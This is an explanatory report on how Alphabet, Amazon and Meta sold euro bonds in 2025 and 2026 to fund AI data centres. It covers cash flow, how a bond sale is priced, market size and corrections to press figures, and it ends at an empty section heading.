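# How US technology companies borrowed in euros to pay for AI in 2026

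## What does it mean for a US technology company to borrow in euros?

A company that needs more money than its business brings in can sell bonds. It takes investors' money now, pays them interest every year and returns the money on a set date. US companies mostly sell their bonds at home, in dollars. In 2025 and 2026, some of the largest, which were building data centres for artificial intelligence (AI), began selling bonds in euros as well. Amazon raised €14.5bn (about $17bn) in March 2026. This was its first bond sale in Europe, according to Bloomberg Law's *How Big Tech's AI Bets Are Fueling a Borrowing Boom* (2026). Alphabet, the parent of Google, sold euro bonds twice that year, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, followed in November.

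Together with Microsoft and Oracle, these companies go by the name of hyperscalers, because they run cloud and AI data centres on a very large scale. A bond that a US company sells in a foreign currency is a reverse Yankee. (A plain Yankee bond goes the other way: a foreign company sells it in the United States, in dollars.)

*Big Tech's AI debt just hit $350bn*, published by the technology news site The Next Web on 10 July 2026, made the euro sales sound alarming. It reported that the five hyperscalers had doubled their debt to $350bn, had "run short of dollars to borrow" and were now crowding into European credit markets, on track to "out-borrow France". It also warned that a start-up in Munich or Paris with no connection to AI could pay more for its loans. Economists call it crowding out when one group's borrowing makes borrowing more expensive or harder for others.

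The headline is wrong about the $350bn, which is the amount the five companies added to their debts, not the total they owe. The figure comes from data compiled by Bloomberg, the financial news company. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Down on AI Infrastructure*, another account of the same Bloomberg report, says the companies added about $350bn over five years, doubling their debts. 新浪网's *AI投资狂潮之下 科技巨头债务规模翻倍* (2026), a fuller version in Chinese, also describes the $350bn as new debt. If this doubled the total, the five owed roughly $350bn at the start and roughly $700bn at the end. The Next Web gives both versions, with "doubled their debt to $350bn" at the top of the article and "piled on about $350bn" a few lines down.

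The five companies paid about $10bn of interest in 2025, which The Next Web calls tiny beside Google's cash flow of "roughly $64bn last quarter". In the Chinese version of the article, the $64bn is what Alphabet had left after its investments, as of the end of March, and it must cover twelve months. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's operations brought in only $42.3bn in the September quarter, before any investment. By the end of September, the twelve-month figure had dropped to $19.7bn, so the five companies' interest for 2025 now equals about half of it.

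### Why such profitable companies borrow

These companies borrow despite making large profits. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results release shows net income of $36.6bn for the three months to September 2026. Alphabet earned $26.2bn for its common shareholders in the same period.

Profit differs from cash flow because of how accountants treat buildings and machines. When Alphabet buys servers, it spends the cash at once but deducts the cost from profit gradually, as depreciation, over the years it uses them. In the September quarter, by Rijo's account, Alphabet spent $51.4bn on property and equipment but deducted only $8.4bn of depreciation from its profit. To judge whether a company can fund its own spending, a lender therefore looks at free cash flow, which is the cash from operations minus capital spending. Alphabet's was $42.3bn minus $51.4bn, or minus $9.1bn.

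Alphabet's quarterly operating cash flow fell 13% from a year earlier, largely because more money was tied up in items such as inventory and unpaid customer bills, and such swings often reverse. Over the first nine months of 2026, operating cash flow rose 13% to $127.1bn, just under $5bn short of the company's $132bn in capital spending. *Alphabet Returns to Euro Bond Market With Seven-Part Offering* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Alphabet issued $45bn of dollar notes and $35.8bn of notes in other currencies over the same period, far more than it needed to cover that shortfall. Alphabet seems to have raised at least part of the money ahead of need, since it plans $195bn to $205bn of capital spending in 2026, which leaves $63bn to $73bn for the last quarter.

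Amazon's gap is much wider. Moltzen (2026), in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge*, puts its operating cash flow in the September quarter at $42.4bn and its purchases of property and equipment at $77.3bn. Over twelve months, Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3bn and free cash flow of minus $42.4bn (the matching 42.4s are a coincidence). A year earlier, twelve-month free cash flow was $14.8bn. Operating cash flow rose 29% in between, but net purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8bn, more than twice the increase in operating cash flow. Amazon plans capital spending of $220bn in 2026, up from $128bn in 2025. D'Innocenzio (2026) notes in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that the $220bn includes robots and satellites as well as AI data centres.

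Meta's capital spending has only just exceeded the cash its operations generate. In *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, Gerut (2026) reported capital spending of $34.9bn in the September quarter, up from $19.4bn a year before, and free cash flow of minus $2.1bn. Meta expects to spend $135bn to $145bn in 2026. *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that this range includes repayments on leased equipment and buildings.

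Microsoft is the exception. It spent $45.2bn in the quarter and its free cash flow stayed positive, according to *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency 财联社. About three-quarters of the money went on short-lived equipment, mainly processors; a year earlier, the share was half. Microsoft expects to spend more than $50bn in the next quarter and about $170bn in 2026 as a whole, according to 陆's *微软最新财报出炉* (2026).

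Moltzen puts Oracle's operating cash flow at $23.1bn and its capital spending at $28.5bn. Oracle's fiscal year differs from those of the other four companies, so its figures are not exactly comparable with theirs.

| Company | Capital spending | Free cash flow | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $77.3bn | about −$35bn | Moltzen |
| Alphabet | $51.4bn | −$9.1bn | Rijo |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | positive | 财联社 |
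| Meta | $34.9bn | −$2.1bn | Gerut |
| Oracle | $28.5bn | about −$5.4bn | Moltzen |

Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, calculates in *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) that the five companies' spending grew from about $97bn in 2020 to more than $400bn in 2025, and projects more than $800bn for 2026. The 2026 total would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. A paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, as reported in EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026), finds that data centre builders' investment nearly matches their operating cash flow. However, the paper's data end in early 2026, before the quarters in which Alphabet's and Meta's free cash flow turned negative. Melissa Otto of S&P Global, whom Gerut cites, expects spending on technology infrastructure to reach $1.2tn in 2027,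 so the gap is unlikely to close soon.

A company in this position can stop buying back its own shares, sell new ones, or borrow. Alphabet did all three in the September quarter, when it bought back no shares, sold $12.4bn of stock and issued $28.7bn of notes. Borrowing lets existing shareholders keep any profit above the interest, but the company must pay the interest whether or not the data centres earn anything.

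Bond sales have grown accordingly. The five companies sold about $150bn of bonds in the five years from 2020 to 2024, about $108bn in 2025, and $159bn in the first five months of 2026, according to Dealogic data cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *In 5 Months, Big Tech Has Borrowed More* (2026). S&P's count had reached $225bn by the end of July, but it also includes related companies such as the chip designer Nvidia, as Ma (2026) notes in *After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can’t last forever*.

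Bonds are only part of what these companies have promised to pay. Ma cites a report by Moody's, a credit rating agency, which found $1.2tn of commitments that do not yet appear on the companies' balance sheets. More than $820bn of that is for data centres still under construction. Once a data centre opens, the company records the rent on it as ordinary debt. Moody's nevertheless judged that the companies' ratings faced no imminent risk.

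Rating agencies grade borrowers from AAA down through AA, A and BBB, with pluses and minuses in between. Ratings of BBB- (Baa3 on Moody's scale) and above count as investment grade, and many funds are allowed to hold little or nothing rated lower. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft are near the top of the scale, but S&P cut Oracle to the lowest investment-grade rating on 9 July 2026, citing its growing spending on AI.

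### How a bond sale runs

A large company hires a group of banks to sell its bonds, and the banks sell the whole issue to investors, usually within a day.

The sale opens when the banks announce to investors who is borrowing, in which currency, and in how many tranches. A tranche is one part of the sale with its own maturity and interest rate, so a single sale can include both a three-year bond and a thirty-year bond. Alphabet offered seven tranches when it returned to the euro market on 2 November 2026.

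The banks give the first price guidance with the announcement. For euro bonds, they quote it as a spread, meaning extra yield, over the mid-swap rate. In a swap, one side pays a fixed rate of interest and the other pays whatever the short-term rate turns out to be. The mid-swap rate is the middle of the market's prices for the fixed side, and it is a neutral measure of the cost of borrowing euros for a given number of years. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so if the banks open a nine-year tranche at 110 basis points over mid-swaps, they are offering investors 1.1 percentage points a year more than the nine-year mid-swap rate.

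Investors then place orders, which the banks record in what they call the book. If a tranche of €2bn attracts €10bn of orders, its cover ratio is five. With that much demand, the banks can lower the spread in one or two steps, perhaps to 95 and then 85 basis points. Some investors reduce or withdraw their orders at each step, so a cover ratio based on peak orders makes the sale look more successful than one based on final orders. Even the final ratio may overstate demand, because investors who expect to receive only a fraction of their order tend to ask for more than they want.

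When the banks judge that a lower spread would lose them buyers they need, they fix the spread and add it to the mid-swap rate at that moment to get the yield. The company and its banks then allocate the bonds, usually favouring investors they expect to hold them over funds that hope to sell at a quick profit. At settlement, some days later, the investors pay and receive the bonds. Informal trading may begin before then.

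To sell new bonds, a borrower generally has to offer a slightly higher yield than its existing bonds pay, and the difference is called the new-issue premium. If a company's existing nine-year bonds yield 3.65% and its new ones 3.73%, the premium is 8 basis points. Amazon had no euro bonds before March 2026, so anyone working out its premium had to estimate it from Amazon's dollar bonds or from the euro bonds of similar companies.

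Private savers cannot easily buy this debt directly. Amazon's euro notes come in minimum amounts of €100,000, the size at which European Union law stops requiring a prospectus for a public offer. The buyers are insurers, pension funds, asset managers and banks. European savers may still own some of Amazon's debt through a pension or a bond fund.

The company can spend the euros in Europe and repay the debt from its European sales, or it can exchange them for dollars through a cross-currency swap. In a swap, the company gives the euros to a bank and receives dollars at that day's exchange rate. Each year the bank pays the company euro interest, which the company passes on to its bondholders, and the company pays the bank dollar interest. At the end, the two sides return the original sums at the original exchange rate, so a rise in the euro doesn't increase the dollars the company needs to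 repay the bond. The euro interest rate in the swap includes a small adjustment, up or down, called the cross-currency basis, which depends on which currency is in greater demand. This adjustment can make a cheap euro bond more expensive once the money is in dollars.

### One Amazon bond in numbers

Amazon's term sheet of 11 March 2026, the document that sets the terms of each tranche, includes notes due in 2035. They have a coupon of 3.700%, a price of 99.774 and a yield of 3.730%.

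The coupon is the yearly interest as a percentage of the face value. An investor who buys the minimum €100,000 of notes receives €3,700 a year for nine years, and then the €100,000 back. The price is also a percentage of face value, so the investor pays €99,774 and gains €226 when the company repays the €100,000. That gain is about €25 a year over nine years, so the yield, the yearly return to someone who pays today's price and holds the notes to maturity, is slightly higher than the coupon.

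The exact link between the three numbers is a sum. A payment that arrives in a year's time is worth less than the same payment today, and at a yield of 3.730% one divides by 1.0373 for each year of waiting. Per €100 of face value:

3.70/1.0373 + 3.70/1.0373² + … + 3.70/1.0373⁹ + 100/1.0373⁹ = 99.774

The nine coupons contribute €27.85 to the total and the final repayment €71.92.

The notes were priced against the mid-swap rate, which stood at 2.900%. Adding the spread of 83 basis points gives the yield of 3.730%. The term sheet also lists the spread over a Bund, a German government bond that is the usual benchmark for safe borrowing in euros. The Bund yielded 2.867%, so this spread was 86.3 basis points. It is 3.3 basis points wider because the Bund yielded that much less than the swap rate. A spread therefore means little unless one knows which rate it is measured against. Only the spread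 over the swap rate is a whole number, as one would expect if the banks negotiated it with investors and the spread over the Bund followed from it.

Once the yield was settled at 3.730%, Amazon rounded the coupon down to 3.700% and sold the bonds slightly below face value to make up the difference.

Of the 3.73% a year that Amazon pays, 2.90 points are the general market rate for borrowing euros for nine years. The other 0.83 points, a little over a fifth of the total, are the spread, which reflects what investors think of Amazon and of this particular bond. Much of the cost of a euro bond depends on European interest rates on the day it is sold, and a company can do little about those except choose when to borrow and in which currency. Each basis point of spread costs Amazon €100,000 a year on every €1bn of notes.

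After the sale, the coupon stays fixed but the price can change. If the yield investors wanted on these notes rose to 3.83% the next day, the same calculation with 1.0383 in place of 1.0373 would give a price of 99.026. A holder of €100,000 of notes would have a paper loss of about €750. Amazon would still pay that holder €3,700 a year, but its next bond would cost it more.

### The market they are selling into

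The euro market for investment-grade corporate bonds is roughly half the size of the dollar one. *Big tech, big debt* (Duquerroy, Furtuna and colleagues, 2026), by four staff members of the European Central Bank (ECB), puts the hyperscalers' euro bonds at around €40bn in August 2026. That is slightly over 1% of the benchmark indices for euro corporate bonds, which implies an investment-grade market of between €3tn and €4tn. The main dollar indices contain more than $7tn of investment-grade corporate bonds. Dollars remain the hyperscalers' main currency by far, and euros make up only about a tenth of their outstanding bonds.

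Net supply, the value of new bonds sold minus old bonds repaid, matters more to investors from year to year than the size of the market. Investors can use the cash from maturing bonds to buy new ones, but to buy the net supply they have to find new money or sell something else. The hyperscalers are new to borrowing in euros and have few old bonds to repay, so nearly everything they sell there adds to net supply.

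Most corporate borrowers in both currencies are rated A or BBB, so a hyperscaler rated AA- or better is fairly unusual for a European bond fund. Duquerroy and colleagues count this as one benefit of hyperscalers entering the euro market. They also caution that AI is a young business, and that the agencies' ratings may rest on assumptions about future revenue and debt that turn out to be wrong.

Maturities differ more between the two markets. US companies routinely sell thirty-year bonds, often to American life insurers and pension funds, while European companies mostly borrow for less than ten years. The average bond in the euro indices has about five years to run, roughly half the figure for dollars. The hyperscalers follow their US practice and sell much longer bonds than other companies in the euro market. Technology companies' weight in euro indices is also about a third of their weight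 in comparable US ones, so European fund managers who wanted to lend to the sector had few bonds to choose from before 2025.

The euro bond market is smaller for historical reasons. Companies in the euro area have long borrowed from banks, where an American company of the same size would have sold bonds. Duquerroy and colleagues write that borrowers and investors often thought the euro market too shallow for very large bond sales. That began to change with quantitative easing, in which central banks buy bonds. From 2016 the ECB and the national central banks of the euro area bought company bonds as well as government ones, and they bought more during the pandemic. Having such a large and dependable buyer lowered yields, which made selling bonds more attractive relative to bank loans and drew in companies that had seldom or never used the market. Duquerroy and colleagues credit this period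 with widening the range of borrowers and making the market a more reliable source of money for big investments.

The central banks stopped adding to their holdings in 2022, and they had bought only the bonds of companies established in the euro area, which would have ruled out Amazon itself. Private investors therefore bought all €14.5bn of the bonds Amazon sold in March 2026, the largest corporate sale in the history of the euro bond market. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that an AI campus drawing one gigawatt of power costs $41bn, so the sale would pay for about two-fifths of one.

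## Which companies have borrowed in euros, and how much?

Three of the five hyperscalers sold euro bonds between April 2025 and November 2026. Alphabet did so four times, and Amazon and Meta once each. The six sales raised €51.75bn, more than half of it (€28.25bn) for Alphabet.

| Date | Company | Amount | Tranches | Maturities and coupons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Alphabet | €6.75bn | 5 | 2029 (2.5%), 2033 (3%), 2037 (3.375%), 2045 (3.875%), 2054 (4%) |
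| November 2025 | Alphabet | €6.5bn | 6 | 2028 (2.375%), 2031 (2.875%), 2034 (3.125%), 2038 (3.5%), 2044 (4%), 2064 (4.375%) |
| March 2026 | Amazon | €14.5bn | 8 | 2028 (floating), 2028 (2.8%), 2030 (3.1%), 2032 (3.35%), 2035 (3.7%), 2039 (4.05%), 2045 (4.45%), 2064 (4.85%) |
| May 2026 | Alphabet | €9bn | 6 | 2030 (3.2%), 2032 (3.45%), 2034 (3.625%), 2039 (4.1%), 2045 (4.5%), 2063 (4.8%) |
| 2 November 2026 | Alphabet | €6bn | 7 | Two to 19 years; one floating, six fixed |
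| 4 November 2026 | Meta | €9bn | 6 | 2031 (4.3%), 2033 (4.65%), 2035 (4.9%), 2038 (5.4%), 2044 (6.05%), 2065 (6.4%) |

A floating tranche has no fixed coupon, and its interest follows short-term market rates instead.

Borrowing became more expensive over these nineteen months. On bonds of about 12 or 13 years, Alphabet agreed to pay 3.375% in April 2025, 3.5% that November and 4.1% in May 2026. Its 2039 notes of November 2026 yielded 4.894% (Ehsan, 2026, *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros*). Part of the rise may reflect higher euro interest rates rather than less trust in Alphabet.

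### Alphabet's first sales, in 2025

Alphabet sold its first euro bonds at the end of April 2025, raising €6.75bn, according to *Alphabet €6.75 billion debut euro notes offering* by Davis Polk, the law firm that advised the banks. It also sold $5bn of dollar bonds that week, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in $5 Billion and Inaugural €6.75 Billion Offering* (2025). The euro bonds were worth around $7.7bn at the time, about 50% more than the dollar bonds.

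The November sale was more conventional. Alphabet's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2025), a filing in which a US company discloses an important event, lists €6.5bn of euro notes and $17.5bn of dollar notes. Both parts included very long bonds, with the last euro notes due in 2064 and the last dollar notes in 2075.

Alphabet was one of many US companies that borrowed in euros in 2025. US borrowers of all kinds raised €84.1bn in euros between January and 21 November 2025, up from €58.4bn in the whole of 2024, as Bui (2025) reports in *Euros run hot as corporate issuers lock in tight funding*. Alphabet's €13.25bn was about a sixth of the total and roughly half of the increase. Borrowers other than hyperscalers issued most of that year's reverse Yankee bonds.

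Hyperscalers appear to have issued no non-dollar bonds in 2024, as The Next Web wrote in July 2026. Alphabet first borrowed in euros in 2025, and in sterling, Swiss francs, yen, Canadian dollars and Australian dollars in 2026. Amazon first borrowed in euros, Swiss francs and sterling in 2026. Meta had never sold a euro bond before November 2026.

Even so, starting the comparison in 2024 exaggerates the growth in euro borrowing. Microsoft sold about €4.1bn of euro bonds in 2013, and Oracle sold €2bn in the same year. Large American technology companies were borrowing in euros long before they had AI data centres to pay for, but they needed more money in 2025 and 2026.

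### Amazon's two days in March 2026

Amazon's sale was by far the largest of the six. Its euro and dollar parts together made the largest corporate bond sale on record, worth $53.8bn. *Amazon makes market history with largest corporate bond sale ever* (2026), from IFR, a trade magazine for bankers, gives the fullest account. Amazon sold eleven tranches in dollars on Tuesday 10 March, raising $37bn, and eight in euros the next day, raising €14.5bn.

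War in the Middle East had pushed oil prices up by 30%, and on Monday the US market for new bonds shut completely. Markets in Asia and Europe steadied overnight, and at about 7:30 on Tuesday morning in New York, Amazon announced both parts of the sale together.

Amazon started with its dollar bonds, when it was already past midday in Frankfurt and too late to price the euro bonds that day. In February, Alphabet had opened its sterling and Swiss franc sales first and added dollars once the working day began in New York, as a company that wants to use the time difference normally would. Starting with dollars meant Amazon had to wait an extra day in a market that had been shut on Monday and could have shut again.

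One of the bankers on the sale told IFR that the state of the market dictated launching the dollar part first. The banks thought this gave them a better chance of setting the tone. Investors placed orders worth $158bn across the two currencies.

Amazon broke the record set by Verizon, the US telephone company, which sold $49bn of bonds in 2013. Amazon's dollar bonds alone were $12bn short of that total, so it broke the record only with its euro bonds included. John Servidea of JPMorgan, the bank that coordinated the dollar and euro sales, said that beating Verizon had not been a motive. The €14.5bn euro sale also set a record as the largest by a company in the euro market.

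IFR describes Amazon's €14.5bn bond sale as part of how the company was raising cash to invest in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, alongside a capital spending plan that then stood at $200bn for the year. Amazon had agreed to invest up to $50bn in OpenAI, which is both a competitor and a big customer of its cloud business. Nobody outside Amazon can tell how much of the bond money went to each purpose, but it would be wrong to count the whole €14.5bn as spending on data centres.

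The sale raised Amazon's borrowings to $122bn, from $58bn at the end of October 2025. In the years before, the company had been paying down debt from its expansion in the 2010s.

Twenty-six other banks worked on the sale with JPMorgan. They earned $84.7m on the dollar part, or about 0.23% of the money raised. This is good business for a single day's selling, though the banks also risk being left with bonds they cannot sell.

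### Alphabet in May, Alphabet and Meta in November

Alphabet returned to the euro market on 5 May 2026. The first report, Reuters' *Alphabet taps euro bond market with six-tranche offering amid AI spending surge* (2026), put the sale at €3bn or more. Alphabet's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) shows that the company sold €9bn, and that the sale closed on 11 May together with one in Canadian dollars. This time the offering had no US dollar part.

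Alphabet's executives stayed up through the night to pitch yen bonds to investors in Tokyo while bankers were still finishing the company's euro and Canadian bond sales, according to Bloomberg's *$300 Billion AI Debt Binge Spreads From Wall Street to Tokyo* (2026).

Its November sale took place in worse conditions. Alphabet's shares had lost almost 19% in October, and on the last Thursday of the month they suffered their largest one-day fall in value, around $500bn, after investors took fright at slow growth in search and high spending on AI. Kitson (2026), in *Alphabet seeks $6bn in bond market as doubts over AI investments grow*, describes the €6bn sale that followed on the Monday as a gauge of investors' confidence. (The headline has the wrong currency.)

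Alphabet sold no bonds longer than 19 years, although each of its three earlier euro sales had included a bond of between 29 and 39 years. The company has not explained whether it avoided longer bonds because investors would have demanded too high an interest rate or because it already had enough long-term debt.

Two days later, Meta's first euro bond sale included €1.5bn of notes due in 2065, with a coupon of 6.4%. Of the €9bn it borrowed, €5bn falls due in 2038 or later. Rijo (2026), in *Meta borrows €9bn in euros, at up to 6.4% until 2065*, calculates that the six tranches will cost Meta €478.75m a year in interest. If Meta keeps all six until they mature, it will pay roughly €7.8bn in interest, nearly half of it on the 2065 notes.

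The day before, Meta had sold $15bn of dollar bonds. Like Amazon, it borrowed in dollars first and then in euros, but in two separate sales. Only weeks earlier, its chief financial officer had told analysts that the company had no specific financing plans to announce.

Meta's banks took €19.5m, or 0.22% of the sale, close to what Amazon paid on its dollar bonds.

### Two of the five, then three

Of the five companies that the July article in The Next Web described as crowding into European debt markets, only Amazon and Alphabet had sold any euro bonds in 2026 by the time it appeared. A Reuters report from about the same time, carried by the stock exchange operator Euronext, mentions only those two, as does Teddy Hodgson of Morgan Stanley, whom it quotes on the move into other currencies. Morningstar's *How Amazon and Alphabet Are Borrowing Billions in Europe for AI* (2026), published in August,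 also names only those two as issuers. Meta became the third issuer in November.

Microsoft had not been selling new euro bonds, but about €2.3bn of the €4.1bn it sold in 2013 remains, due in 2028 and 2033. The ECB therefore includes it among the hyperscalers with euro bonds, and Duquerroy and colleagues chart the average spread on the euro bonds of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. Microsoft also had the least need to borrow in any currency, because its free cash flow was still positive.

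Oracle repaid the last of its 2013 euro bonds in July 2025, and there is no sign that it has sold new ones. Its low credit rating would have made new bonds riskier for European investors than those of Alphabet or Amazon.

Duquerroy and colleagues at the ECB estimate that the hyperscalers had around €40bn of euro bonds outstanding in August 2026. By then, Alphabet had sold €22.25bn and Amazon €14.5bn. Adding Microsoft's €2.3bn of old bonds gives about €39bn, which is close to the ECB's total.

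The match is close enough to suggest that no large sale is missing. A note under the ECB's chart lists Amazon twice among the announcement dates of euro sales, which would imply a second Amazon sale before late August. The second listing is probably a mistake, but if there was another sale, it must have been small.

Amazon's €14.5bn bond sale was the only one in euros by a hyperscaler in the first quarter of 2026. It was larger than the €13.25bn that Alphabet sold in 2025, but smaller than the earlier total of more than €19bn that includes Microsoft's and Oracle's 2013 sales. This contradicts a claim by Shreena Dasani, a trader at the investment firm Neuberger Berman, who told Morningstar that the five largest technology companies issued more investment-grade debt in euros in that quarter than in all previous years combined. Dasani may have meant a different five companies, but if Apple is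 among them, the claim is even less accurate, because Apple has sold euro bonds repeatedly since 2014.

### The 2026 total against the €50bn forecast

The four sales of 2026 raised €38.5bn: €14.5bn for Amazon, €15bn for Alphabet and €9bn for Meta. That is nearly triple the €13.25bn that hyperscalers borrowed in euros in 2025.

Hyperscalers borrowed less in euros in 2026 than Morgan Stanley had forecast. Yoruk Bahceli of Reuters reported on 1 June that the bank expected them to borrow around €50bn over the year, and The Next Web repeated the figure in July. The total was €23.5bn on 1 June, so they would have had to borrow another €26.5bn in seven months to reach the forecast. They borrowed €15bn, all within three days in November.

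That leaves a gap of €11.5bn. No further euro sale seems to have followed Meta's by early December. Alphabet kept borrowing, but in other currencies. *Anleger reißen sich um die ersten Asien-Anleihen von Alphabet* (2026), a German news report, describes the company's first bonds in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars in the second week of November, and Reuters' *Alphabet raises $6 billion in Canadian bond offering* (2026) reports a C$6bn sale disclosed on 20 November. One more euro sale the size of Amazon's would still take the year's total past €50bn. But companies rarely attempt one that large in the second half of December, when many investors have closed their books, so the total will probably end up about a quarter below the forecast.

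The €50bn forecast was reasonable, given that it depended on the plans of three or four finance departments. But when the July article presented €50bn as roughly what American companies were about to borrow, they had borrowed less than half that amount.

The ECB's €40bn includes every hyperscaler euro bond that investors held in August, regardless of when it was issued. The €38.5bn is the amount the companies sold during 2026, including €15bn sold after the ECB's count. None of the bonds from 2025 and 2026 falls due before 2028, so the amount outstanding after Meta's sale must be around €54bn.

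Morningstar, using Bloomberg's data, reports that Alphabet and Amazon issued about €17.5bn of euro bonds in the first half of 2026. The companies' own filings, which are the better source, show €23.5bn.

A more common mistake is to read a total for "European currencies" as euro borrowing. *Europe Is Financing the US AI Buildout*, a note published by the investment firm Apollo in October 2026, says that hyperscalers had raised $48bn in European currencies so far that year, more than triple the amount for all of 2025. The total includes sterling and Swiss francs. By then, Amazon and Alphabet had sold euro bonds worth about $27bn, sterling bonds worth about $13bn and Swiss franc bonds worth about $8bn, which add up to Apollo's figure.

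The hyperscalers borrowed in three European currencies in 2026 but only one, the euro, in 2025, so the growth rate is much lower when only euros are counted. Their euro borrowing up to October 2026 was 1.8 times that of 2025, and the two November sales raised it to nearly three times.

Hyperscalers also became a larger part of the reverse Yankee market. By 1 June 2026, non-financial US companies had borrowed more than €60bn in euros that year, a record according to Bahceli, and Amazon and Alphabet had borrowed nearly two-fifths of it. Alphabet's share was about a sixth in 2025, according to Bui, who counts somewhat differently. Duquerroy and colleagues used the same measure for both years and found that the hyperscalers' share had almost doubled by August.

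### How large is the euro beside the other currencies?

The euro was the first foreign currency that Alphabet and Amazon borrowed in, and it remains the largest by amount borrowed. The table totals the debt that the hyperscalers sold in currencies other than the US dollar in 2026. Dollar values are approximate and use exchange rates from near the sale dates.

| Currency | Alphabet | Amazon | Meta | Total in US dollars |
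|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro | €15bn | €14.5bn | €9bn | about $44bn |
| Canadian dollar | C$14.5bn | C$14bn | – | about $20bn |
| Sterling | £5.5bn | £4.25bn | – | about $13bn |
| Swiss franc | CHF 3.1bn | about CHF 3.2bn | – | about $8bn |
| Yen and Australian dollar | ¥576.5bn and A$5.5bn | – | – | about $7.5bn |

Euros make up a little under half of the foreign total, which excludes Alphabet's bonds in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars. The Canadian dollar ranks second, which is perhaps surprising because Canada's bond market is far smaller than the euro area's and gets little attention in articles about AI debt.

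Alphabet began its series of bond sales in February with sterling and Swiss francs, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Record Inaugural £5.5 Billion and CHF 3.055 Billion Bonds Issuances* (2026). The sterling sale included a bond due in 2126. Amazon did not sell bonds in sterling until September, according to Bahceli's *Amazon raises almost $6 billion in first sterling bond sale*. Subtracting Alphabet's Swiss franc sale from the CHF 6.26bn that Morningstar gives for the two companies together leaves about CHF 3.2bn for Amazon.

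Alphabet's C$8.5bn bond sale in Canada in May was then the largest corporate bond offering in the country's history, according to the trade magazine Canadian Lawyer. Amazon broke that record with a C$14bn sale, which its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) shows closed on 12 June.

Alphabet's own filings contain two errors that other accounts have repeated. The May filing gives the Canadian sale as C$9.5bn, but the four tranches it lists add up to C$8.5bn, the figure in Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in €9 Billion Offering and Inaugural C$8.5 Billion Offering* (2026). The difference is about $700m. Ten days later, Alphabet (2026) reported its yen sale as ¥576.9bn, but the seven tranches in Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Inaugural ¥576.5 Billion Offering* (2026) add up to ¥576.5bn, a trivial difference of a few million dollars.

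The hyperscalers' euro bonds made up slightly over 1% of the euro corporate indices in August. In sterling, Alphabet alone was the fourth-largest borrower in one of the main corporate indices by the end of April, after a single round of sales, and the sixth-largest in Swiss francs, according to Bahceli's June report. Investors who buy only sterling bonds were therefore exposed to the AI boom sooner, and in a more concentrated form, than those who buy euro bonds.

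Bank of America calculated that non-dollar bonds had doubled as a share of the hyperscalers' borrowing, to 30% in 2026, Bahceli reported on 1 June. The individual sales support this. By that date, Alphabet and Amazon had sold roughly $50bn of non-dollar bonds in 2026, a little under a third of the $159bn sold by all five companies. In 2025, Alphabet's two euro sales raised about $15bn, or 14% of the total of roughly $108bn.

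Companies differ widely from the 30% average. Oracle sold no euro bonds, and Meta sold none until November. Alphabet is far above the average. In the first nine months of 2026, Alphabet issued $45bn of notes in dollars and $35.8bn, or 44% of the total, in other currencies.

Alphabet borrowed in US dollars twice, raising $20bn in February (Cleary Gottlieb, *Alphabet in $20 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering*, 2026) and $25bn in August (Cleary Gottlieb, *Alphabet in $25 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering*, 2026). It also borrowed in six other currencies, the last being the Australian dollar in late August, when it sold A$5.5bn of notes (Cleary Gottlieb, *Alphabet in Inaugural A$5.5 Billion AUD-Denominated Bonds Offering*, 2026). The €9bn of euro notes it sold in May were worth about $10.5bn, which is 29% of its foreign-currency borrowing over the nine months and 13% of all the notes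 it issued.

The euro's share was about the same for the five companies together. They had issued more than $200bn of debt in 2026 by early September, according to figures Bahceli cites from LSEG, a financial data company, and Amazon's and Alphabet's euro bonds made up at most 14% of it. The ECB's figure of close to 10% is lower because it covers all the companies' outstanding bonds, including those from years when they borrowed almost entirely in dollars.

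## Had the dollar bond market run out of room?

Hyperscalers still borrowed mainly in dollars in 2026, but The Next Web said they had run short of them. Its article appeared on 10 July, three days after Amazon drew unusually few orders for a $25bn bond sale in the United States. Bankers had been warning since the spring that the dollar market might become saturated. Saturation can mean several things, most of them less severe than investors running out of money.

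### What saturation can mean

Some investors cap the amount they lend to any one company, as Randy Vogel of the investment firm Wilmington Trust points out in Marketplace's *Why big tech is raising money in euros* (2026). A $10bn fund with a 2% cap, for example, could hold up to $200m of Amazon's bonds. It then couldn't buy more, whatever the yield, until some matured or the fund grew. Funds have different caps and reach them at different times, so companies can still sell bonds, but the buyers who still have room can ask for better terms.

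Many funds also measure their performance against an index, a list of bonds in which each borrower counts in proportion to its debt. When a company borrows more, its share of the index rises, and funds that track the index must buy more of its bonds, whatever their managers think of the company. Managers who choose their own bonds may not want more and more of their clients' money to depend on AI, and if they hold less than the index does, other investors have to hold more.

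An investor without fresh cash has to sell something before buying a new bond. Duquerroy and colleagues describe how investors may cut other holdings to buy into a large hyperscaler bond sale. The natural choice is to sell whatever most resembles the new bond, such as an older one from the same company. This selling lowers the older bond's price and raises its yield. Banks price new bonds against old ones, so the company also pays more to borrow.

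The new-issue premium, the extra yield over the borrower's existing bonds, reflects all of these pressures. It can be close to zero when investors want more of a company's debt than they can get. Once they have enough, the banks have to raise the premium until orders cover the sale. Investors may therefore require a high premium even when they have plenty of money.

### How much the dollar market had taken on

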